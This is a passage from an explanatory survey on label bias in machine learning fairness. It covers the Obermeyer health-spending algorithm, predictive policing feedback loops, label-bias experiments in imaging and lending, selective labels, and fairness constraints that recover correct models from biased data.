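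This answers the claim that race cannot be a cause, but it does not settle which facts an experimenter should change. Mossé and colleagues say that this choice requires moral judgement. Any change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird, but signals of race are less uniform in their effects. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. A test that used only names would leave out dialect as a signal of race.

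## How past discrimination enters the record

Developers train and test models on records that employers, hospitals and police forces keep for their own purposes. Past discrimination can distort the labels and features in these records and affect which events are recorded.

### Past decisions as labels

An employer can use past applications, labeled with its recruiters' decisions, to train a model that screens applicants. The employer wants to predict who can do the job, but the model learns whom the recruiters chose. If the recruiters rejected capable applicants from one group, the model learns to give similar applicants low scores.

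Suppose a firm received 10,000 applications with white-sounding names and 10,000 with Black-sounding names, and called people back at the rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Its records would label about 970 people in the first group as suitable and 650 in the second. If a better résumé also raised callbacks less for the second group, as in the experiment, a model trained on these callbacks could learn to give that group's experience less weight. Removing the names would not prevent this if addresses or universities also indicate race.

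The employer could use performance reviews as labels instead, but reviews exist only for people the firm hired. Race and gender biases also affect supervisors' ratings, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

### Health spending as a stand-in for health

That study is mainly about a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

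The algorithm's target was the need for care, and its label was a patient's total medical spending over a year. Its features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

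Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the scores with illness as well as with spending. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the scores were close to calibrated for spending. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

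Both findings can be true because health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, with less spent on surgery and specialists but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Relations with doctors also affect the care patients receive. In an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

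Even if every spending figure in such a record is correct, the label will still understate Black patients' need. Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients in the study were so much sicker than white patients that their care cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540.

To see how this affected places in the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They took places from healthier white patients above the cut-off and gave them to sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a corrected algorithm would do, because it came from these swaps rather than a retrained model. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick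 white patient below the cut-off could not gain a place.

The more useful results for that purpose come from three new models, which the researchers trained the same way on the hospital's data but with different labels. "Avoidable" spending here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
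|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. All three labels seem reasonable, and a developer who judged the models only by how well they predicted spending would have chosen the first label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to combine health with spending, while keeping the same features and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

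### Arrests and reported crime

A crime enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer discovers it, and the police then decide to record it. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports and police on the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But officers often find drug possession and drink-driving by looking for them, so records of these offences depend heavily on where officers look.

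Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city. The police, however, had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. (The article calls the records arrests, but Lum later explained in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they were a version of the department's crime reports.)

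Lum and Isaac then ran the records through the algorithm published by PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crime will occur. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. If the police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. The comparison assumes that a national health survey describes Oakland well and that people answer it honestly. Some people may hide their drug use from the survey, but they have much more reason to hide it from the police.

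Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime a more reliable measure of offending, because officers have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Within the same state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mainly because arrest rates were lower where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, and that residents who distrust the police are less likely to cooperate.

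Discrimination can make a group's recorded offending too low as well as too high. An arrest record that is too short because of discrimination may lower an offender's risk score, but it also means that a victim got less help.

Counting residents' reports instead of arrests has a similar weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which the model predicted fewer crime hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the real crime rate. Police also treat reports differently depending on who makes them. In Kensington, researchers found that officers tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, and that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

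*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for gaps in crime reporting by comparing each area's reports with those of similar areas. The comparison can show an auditor where to look, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the reports.

### Features that record some groups less well

Most tools for predicting reoffending also use the number of a person's prior arrests or convictions as a feature. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by members of group A and one in ten by members of group B. A person with two arrests would then have committed about 10 offences if they belong to group A and about 20 if they belong to group B. A tool that counts arrests gives both people the same score.

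Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the effect on four risk scores in current use. They calculated the scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest histories, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to arrest, and divided each person's arrests by that rate to estimate their total offences. When they compared people with similar estimated offending instead of similar arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0%.

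The second comparison relies on strong assumptions. Nobody knows which people in the sample committed the offences that did not lead to arrest, so the researchers assigned those offences by a rule. They also used national arrest rates, which may not fit one Texas county. Still, the calculation shows how a tool can appear nearly even-handed when an auditor assumes that people with equal arrest records have offended equally.

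The health-care algorithm's features may have had the same kind of problem. Black patients in the study were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. Doctors can't diagnose a condition in someone they haven't seen, so insurance claims may leave out more of Black patients' illnesses. Missing diagnoses could also affect the improved label, because it counts diagnosed chronic conditions.

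### Patrols that produce their own data

Once a model is in use, its decisions help create the data that will train the next version. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a model of two districts and one officer. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and adds any crime discovered to the record.

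Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but because of heavier past patrols in A, the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Patrols discover 10 crimes a day on average, split between the districts in the same proportion as the patrols. Patrols do not prevent crime, and nobody deletes old records. The table gives district A's share of recorded crime under three rules.

| Rule | Start | After 10 days | After 100 days |
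|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols are proportional to recorded crime | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All patrols go to the district with more recorded crime | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| Patrols are proportional, and residents also report 5 crimes a day in each district | 60% | 56% | 52% |

Under the first rule, the gap persists. On the first day, patrols discover 6 crimes in A and 4 in B, so the record becomes 66 to 44 and A's share is still 60%. The police could continue for years without learning that the districts are equal. With a single officer moving at random, A's final share is 60% only on average, and luck in the early days can raise or lower it. If the record starts with just one crime in each district, Ensign and colleagues' result implies that every final split is equally likely.

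The gap grows under the second rule because the police never look in B. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's method on artificial crimes spread evenly across a map. Hotspots appeared when police went only to the ten top-ranked areas, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the limited number of patrols, rather than the prediction method, may have caused the hotspots.

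Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime can also widen the gap between districts that differ only slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B, all patrols eventually go to B, though this may take a long time. If a full day's patrols would discover 10 crimes in A or 11 in B, and the record again starts at 60 for A and 40 for B, B needs nearly two years just to catch up. The shift is faster in systems that give less weight to old records, as PredPol does.

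The gap shrinks under the third rule because residents' reports don't depend on where the patrols are. This works only if the reports are accurate. If residents of B reported half as many crimes as residents of A, the recorded split between the districts would end up wrong. Patrols that prevent crime could also reduce the gap, since the district with more patrols would have less crime to discover.

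Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that patrols discover in the places they visit most. With 60% of patrols in district A, the police would discard 60% of the crimes discovered there and 40% of those in district B. Of the 6 crimes discovered in A and the 4 in B on the first day, an average of 2.4 would remain in each district. In simulations with Oakland data, this correction brought patrols close to the correct split, while the uncorrected model sent every officer to one district.

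Less evidence comes from real patrols. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013, PredPol's algorithm chose the target areas on some days and police analysts chose them on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The algorithm used crimes that the public usually reports, mainly burglary and car theft, whereas the Oakland study used drug crimes, which officers more often discover themselves. The result suggests the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have been biased too. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting feedback, because both kinds of day took place in the same divisions and a distorted record could have affected both.

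Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, in a 300-day simulation based on Baltimore's crime records. Both developed bias through feedback. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But the researchers warn that its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some settings the extra police went to white neighbourhoods, so a city cannot assume that its records will produce the same pattern as Oakland's.

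### Missing people and wrong labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested which faults in training data do the most damage by introducing them in controlled amounts into seven datasets. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered records.

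The table shows some of the results for equal opportunity. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the groups' chances of a favourable prediction, counting only people with a favourable label. In the X-ray data, the favourable label is a diagnosis, because it leads to treatment.

| Data and protected attribute | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
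|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Community crime rates, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons, while changing a fifth of the favourable labels did so in four. A model trained on wrong labels learns a false pattern, whereas removing a group probably has less effect because the features often predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model trained on one still works fairly well for the other.

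Label bias did little damage in the employment and COMPAS data, where the features reveal less about race. Given one white person and one non-white person from the employment data, a model could tell which was which from their other features about 68% of the time. For a man and a woman in the income data, the figure was 93%. Features that reveal a protected attribute are called proxies. Without strong proxies, a model cannot easily single out the group with the wrong labels, so the damage spreads to everyone. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the income data, label bias widened the gap less. When they added no label bias, removing the single strongest proxy greatly reduced the gaps between married and unmarried people in the income data but barely changed the gaps by race in the employment data.

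The "unaltered" labels may also be biased, since those in the COMPAS data depend on arrests, so the experiment measures the effect of additional bias. It also adds that bias at random, whereas real employers and police forces discriminate in more patterned ways.

These results weaken the case for a common remedy, collecting more data about the disadvantaged group. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but if the new labels come from the same source, they repeat the same bias. The maker of the health-care algorithm had data on 3.7 million patients, but the bias remained because every record used spending as the label. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, when a fifth of the group's favourable labels were wrong, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons if the training data excluded the group. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they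 are weak evidence for excluding the group.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. More data helped in the income and X-ray examples, and an auditor needs enough people from each group to test a model. When good data about a group are scarce, the researchers recommend prioritizing testing over training. They also advise developers to compare several possible labels.

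### When a model is less biased than its record

A model can be less biased than the people whose decisions it was trained on. In the most extreme test on the employment data, the altered training records labelled every non-white person as not employed. The resulting model had a gap of only 9 points, because it could not reliably infer who was white. The errors in the record also harmed white people, because the model became worse at identifying those who had jobs.

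A developer can do better by choosing a label that does not depend on the biased decisions. In the hospital study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for some of their choices, but the comparison suggests that a model with a better label can find sick Black patients whom both the original algorithm and the doctors missed.

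Even a better model helps only if people act on it. Zilka and colleagues cite simulations in which risk tools predict more accurately than judges. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac, who found that introducing a risk tool in Virginia changed neither incarceration nor crime rates, and found no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing. Nobody knows how much attention the judges paid to the scores.

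## What a fairness test reports when the record is wrong

Suppose a clinic serves two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 400 people in each group need extra care. Its record lists all 400 in group A but only 200 in group B, because the other 200 rarely see a doctor. The clinic tests two models against this record: a copying model, which flags exactly the people the record lists, and a complete model, which flags all 800 patients who need extra care.

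| | Copying model, A | Copying model, B | Complete model, A | Complete model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| People in need whom the model misses | 0 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

The complete model makes no mistakes, but it flags 200 of the 800 people in group B whom the record lists as not in need. An auditor would count these 200 as false positives, so the complete model would fail equalized odds and predictive parity. The copying model would pass both, even though it misses half of the people in need in group B. Both models would pass equal opportunity, since each finds everyone the record lists as in need.

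The copying model fails only one of the standard criteria, demographic parity, because it selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B. But those rates would be right if only 200 people in group B needed care. The clinic needs information from outside its record to find out whether that is the case.

### Measuring with a biased ruler

Ceccon and colleagues kept unaltered labels for testing, so they could see how wrong labels affected their models. Researchers in medical imaging have used the same approach to find out what an auditor who lacked the better labels would see.

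Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans. Each tumour in their data had two outlines, one by expert radiologists and one by a computer program that was less accurate for younger women. They trained a model on the expert outlines, with 349 patients from each of three age groups, and scored the model's outlines against both sets. The score, called Dice, is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size, so 1 is a perfect match.

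| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for scoring | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automated | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Automated | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

An auditor with only the automated outlines would have overestimated the age gap by 40%. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the automated outlines also widened the true gap by 66%.

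The 40% figure is less certain than it looks. The variation in scores between patients gives each gap a standard error of about 0.017, as large as the difference between the measured and true gaps. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both gaps come from the same predictions for the same patients. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the older patients' expert outlines with automated ones, and the gap rose to 0.057, which they described as stable.

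Wrong labels can also hide a gap. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 photographs of faces with known outlines. They left the men's outlines unchanged, shrank a chosen share of the women's, and trained models on the result. They scored the overlap between two outlines as a percentage of the area covered by either one.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the altered outlines | True gap |
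|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

As the labels got worse, the measured gap narrowed slightly while the true gap tripled. This is probably because a model trained when half the outlines are correct still draws women's faces at nearly the right size, so it loses points whenever the test outline is too small. When three quarters of the outlines are too small, the model learns to draw them too small and matches most of the wrong labels, much like the clinic's copying model.

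An auditor could not correct for this by assuming that wrong labels always hide unfairness, or always exaggerate it. The measured gap was about twice the true gap at 50% and little more than half of it at 75%. When the researchers enlarged half of the outlines instead of shrinking them, they measured a gap of 8.3 points where the true gap was 1.7. (The paper says that shrinking half of the outlines makes the measured gap too small, but the figures in the table show the opposite.)

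The errors in these studies came from software or from the researchers, but *Medicine After Death* (Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen, 2025) used the COMPAS data, which contain two real sets of labels, one known to be highly biased and one widely accepted as a stand-in for the target. With the biased labels, the tests misdiagnosed the model's unfairness and led to the wrong corrections. Tools that explain which features a model relies on also produced different results for models trained on the two sets.

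### Thresholds set on wrong labels

Developers also use recorded labels to choose the threshold at which a model flags someone, so wrong labels can do damage at this step even if the model itself is good. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. The groups were images from three scanner manufacturers, rather than groups of people, and a model can tell them apart perfectly. To create label bias, they took one group's patients in the second-densest of four tissue categories and relabelled 30% of them as not dense.

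They then set the threshold so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would be false positives. When the bias affected Hologic, whose scanners produced 89% of the images, the model found 89.8% of the dense Hologic images if the validation labels were correct, but 51.8% if they were biased. A model trained without bias found 91.5%.

The drop comes from the limit on false positives. For every 1,000 dense Hologic images, there are about 1,000 that are not dense. Relabelling moves about 270 dense images into the non-dense class, bringing it to 1,270, so the developer allows 127 false positives. But the 270 relabelled images still look dense. To stay within the limit, the developer has to raise the threshold until the model flags fewer than half of them, and the model then misses many correctly labelled dense images too.

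Correcting the validation labels repaired most of the damage in this case, without retraining. It helped much less when the bias affected a small group. Fujifilm's scanners produced 2.7% of the images. When the labels on those images were biased, the model found 75.0% of the dense ones with correct validation labels and 72.8% with biased validation labels, while a model trained without bias found 92.3%. The biased model had learned the wrong pattern only for that group, and a single threshold chosen mainly to suit Hologic's images could not correct this.

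Stanley and colleagues also assigned images to three groups at random, so that the model could not distinguish the groups, and relabelled images in one group. With biased validation labels, the model identified about 83% of dense images in every group, down from about 91%. Comparing the groups would have shown no unfairness, although the model had become worse for all three.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

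A lender's record can be misleading even if every label in it is correct, because it has no labels for the applicants the lender refused. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. The lender never learns the facts in the last two rows of the table.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 400 | 400 |
| Approved, defaulted | 100 | 100 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 300 |
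| Refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 200 |

Equal opportunity compares how often people who would repay get a loan in each group. In group A, 400 of the 500 reliable applicants got a loan, or 80%. In group B, 400 of 700 did, or 57%. The lender cannot calculate either figure because it doesn't know how many of the 500 people it refused in each group would have repaid. Each rate could be anywhere from 44%, if all of them would have, to 100%, if none would have. The lender can still compare selection rates and how often approved applicants repay, and both are the same in the two groups.

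Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender cannot measure equal opportunity from approved applicants alone. Every reliable applicant in that pool has a loan, so their approval rate is 100% in each group and the gap is always zero. In their simulation of lending, three methods that tried to close the gap among approved applicants left true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 for a method that ignored fairness.

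Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes, as lenders do in reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how mistakes in those predictions distort the result. For the gap between two groups' repayment rates, among all applicants,

measured gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is the average of predicted minus actual repayment for those applicants. In the example, the true repayment rates are 70% in group B and 50% in group A, a gap of 20 points. Suppose the predicted repayment rate for refused applicants is 20% in each group. This is correct for group A, but the true rate in group B is 60%, so e_B is −0.4. With half of each group refused, the measured gap is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. Equal opportunity also appears to hold, because in each group 400 of the 500 applicants counted as reliable have a loan.

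To estimate the errors among refused applicants, Valdrighi and colleagues look at approved applicants and give more weight to those who resemble the refused ones. This method assumes that every kind of applicant who might be refused had some chance of approval. A lender that has always turned away people with low scores has no approved applicants to compare them with. The method also assumes that the decision depended only on features in the record. If loan officers refused people because of something they noticed in an interview, approved applicants with identical files may not be a good guide to how those people would have behaved.

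The method therefore encourages the lender to approve some applicants it is unsure about and learn from the results. In the lending simulation, it reduced the average gap in equal opportunity to 3 points, compared with 5 for a method given every true outcome. A version that refused the least promising applicants, which breaks the first assumption, still kept the gap to 5. However, lenders using the method made less money. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units, and those using the method averaged a balance of 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for those using methods with wide gaps. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the target of a gap below 5 points.

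Even with an outcome for every applicant, the record would leave out people who never applied. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, give the example of a firm with such a reputation for discrimination that women know not to apply. The firm's hiring may look fair to an auditor who compares its hires with its applicants.

### Checking a sample of labels

The most direct remedy is to check part of the record by examining patients. The clinic could choose 100 patients at random from the 800 in group B whom its record lists as not in need, and have doctors examine them. On average, 25 would need care. The clinic would then know that the record for group B was badly wrong, and that many of the complete model's "false positives" were not mistakes.

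If doctors check the record by examining patients, they have to choose patients from the whole group, not only from those the model flags. Otherwise they will miss people who have the condition but are neither flagged by the model nor diagnosed in the record. Doctors can examine patients who have no diagnosis, but some labels can't be checked at all. For example, an employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

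Searching for suspicious labels by computer takes less work. In the face experiment, Parikh and colleagues trained models on part of the data, applied them to the rest, and counted the places where a model's confident prediction differed from the label. With correct labels, the rate of suspected errors was about 3% for both sexes. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate rose to 15% for women and stayed at about 3% for men, and the method also detected that the outlines were too small. When they shrank all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the models had learned the wrong outlines and their predictions no longer differed from them.

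They also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, without altering the labels. The rate of suspected errors was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. Doctors may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or those images may have been harder for the models, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations. An auditor can use it to decide which labels to check first, but someone still has to check them.

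### Gaps that are due to chance

Chance affects an estimate more when fewer labels are checked. With 100 patients checked, the clinic's estimate that 25% of the people listed as healthy need care has a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points, so the record for group B might be missing anywhere from 130 to 270 people who need care.

Chance can also make error rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. Auditors often report the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points out that this gap can never be negative, so random variation tends to push it above zero. Suppose a model's actual false positive rate is 20% in each of five groups, and an auditor measures it on 100 people per group. The measured gap will average about 9 points. The paper therefore compares each gap with the one that chance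 alone would produce.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports an audit of a system for moderating online content in which the largest gap in error rates was well above the auditors' 5-point minimum for concern but was not statistically significant. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes most methods for reporting the uncertainty without helping an auditor decide whether to correct the model, watch it, collect more data or do nothing.

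Even with a million patients, a clinic that kept its records the same way would measure a false positive rate for the complete model of 25% in group B and zero in group A, and the difference would be statistically significant.

### Comparing several stand-ins

When nobody can observe the target, an auditor can test a model against several labels that stand in for it. The health-care algorithm used spending as its label, and researchers found its bias by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, show what can happen if a developer tests only one label. They trained a model to predict spending without using race, on an artificial dataset that imitates the hospital's records. Among patients with the same score, white patients' care cost more than Black patients' care. A developer who saw only this result would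 think that the model overestimated Black patients' spending, and could correct the error by adding race to the model.

Mhasawade and colleagues made that correction. Black and white patients who scored near the hospital's cutoff for considering extra help then had the same costs, so the model became fairer by that label. But Black patients already had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the correction widened that difference, making the model less fair when judged by chronic conditions.

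They also explain what an auditor can conclude from each test when the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that among people with the same true need, it does not depend on their group. An unbiased stand-in may still contain many random errors. If people with the same score differ by group on an unbiased stand-in, they must also differ by group in true need. The reverse is less certain, because random errors can hide a real difference from the test. A failed test on an unbiased stand-in is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one.

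This only helps an auditor who knows that at least one stand-in for need is unbiased, and analyzing the record cannot establish that. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, although missed diagnoses may distort it too. If every available stand-in understates one group's need, they may agree with each other even though all of them are wrong.

### How much could the errors matter?

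An auditor who cannot correct the labels can still ask how far the results could change if a given share of the labels were wrong. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest and so misses people who reoffend without being caught. In their hypothetical example, arrests reveal every Black reoffender but miss white reoffenders equal to 12% of all white defendants, which would mean the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

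ProPublica's data include 2,454 white defendants, so this means 294 hidden reoffenders. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, 349 had a high score. If h of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, then

true false positive rate = (349 − h) / (1,488 − 294)

Since h can be anything from 0 to 294, the true rate lies between 5% and 29%. The same reasoning gives ranges for the other measures. The table also shows what happens if hidden reoffenders received high scores as often as those who were arrested.

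| | White, as recorded | White, possible range | White, if hidden reoffenders scored like arrested ones | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5–29% | 16% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 48% | 28% |
| Precision | 59% | 59–94% | 77% | 63% |

Many people attributed the gaps in COMPAS's error rates between Black and white defendants to the groups' different rates of reoffending. Under this assumption, the groups reoffend at equal rates, but neither gap can close because the false positive rate for white defendants is at most 29% and their false negative rate is at least 37%. The developer's defence was that high scores were about equally accurate for both groups, which would be true only if about 33 of the 294 hidden reoffenders had high scores. If the hidden reoffenders scored like other reoffenders, high scores were considerably more accurate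 for white defendants than for Black defendants.

All of this depends on the assumed 12%, which is more plausible for drug offences than for violent crime. An auditor can repeat the calculation with other figures, including ones where arrests miss more Black reoffenders, but cannot tell from the arrest record which figure is right.

Fawkes and colleagues automated such calculations, so that an auditor can choose a fairness criterion and a type of error and have a computer find the best and worst cases. They examined 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness, and all had at least one of three problems: a label that was only a stand-in for the target, missing people or outcomes, or outcomes that depended on another of the organisation's policies. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds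 on US census incomes, the true gap could be the largest possible with errors in at most 5% of the labels and at most 5% of people missing.

A few wrong labels can change an error rate substantially. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are recorded as having the outcome, and a model flags them all. If another 50 people had the outcome but were neither recorded nor flagged, the false negative rate is 50 of 150, or 33%, instead of zero. These are worst cases, in which every label error falls where it distorts the result most. Assumptions about how the errors arise narrow the range, as in the fourth column of the COMPAS table, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security and advise auditors to begin with as few assumptions as possible.

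Across the 14 datasets, errors affected demographic parity least, largely because it does not use the labels, and predictive parity most.

### When a fairness constraint repairs the damage

Under some conditions, a developer can train the right model on biased labels by requiring it to satisfy a fairness criterion on those same labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves this for equal opportunity.

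Suppose the clinic's record omits 240 of the 400 people in need in group B at random, so nothing in their files sets them apart from the 160 it includes. Flagging all 400 would produce 240 recorded errors, while flagging none would produce 160, so a model trained to make as few recorded errors as possible flags nobody in group B.

Under equal opportunity, a model that finds none of the recorded cases in group B must also find none in group A, which adds 400 errors, for a total of 560. Flagging all 800 people in need produces only 240 errors against the record, so the trained model correctly flags them all. The requirement works because, when omissions are random, a model that finds a certain share of all the people in need finds about the same share of those in the record.

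The general condition, when the only fault is that some positive labels in group B are wrongly negative, is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best possible model, and ν is the share of group B's positive labels that are recorded wrongly. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the left-hand side is 0.4. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds for any ν below 1. The condition requires group A to be large enough, and its labels clear enough, to outweigh the misleading labels in group B.

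Equalized odds rules out the correct model here. That model flags 240 of the 840 people in group B whom the record lists as not in need, a false positive rate of 29%, compared with zero in group A. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a decision-maker sees only an unreliable version of the truth. The ordinary best rule satisfies equalized odds if the errors affect both groups alike, but if the same number of errors all fall on one group, only rules that ignore the data satisfy it.

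Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails too, which is true when people in need are missing from group B's data, because the correct model then selects a smaller share of the people who remain. But when those people are included but mislabeled, as in the example, the correct model selects 40% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the correct model. They also prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

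These results depend on the groups being alike in ways that a developer may be unable to confirm. Blum and Stangl assume that the best model selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both. Suppose instead that the best model is wrong 10% of the time in both groups but selects half of group A and a fifth of group B. It then finds 90% of the people in need in group A and 69% in group B, so it fails equal opportunity even on a perfect record. Requiring equal opportunity would push the developer towards a worse model.

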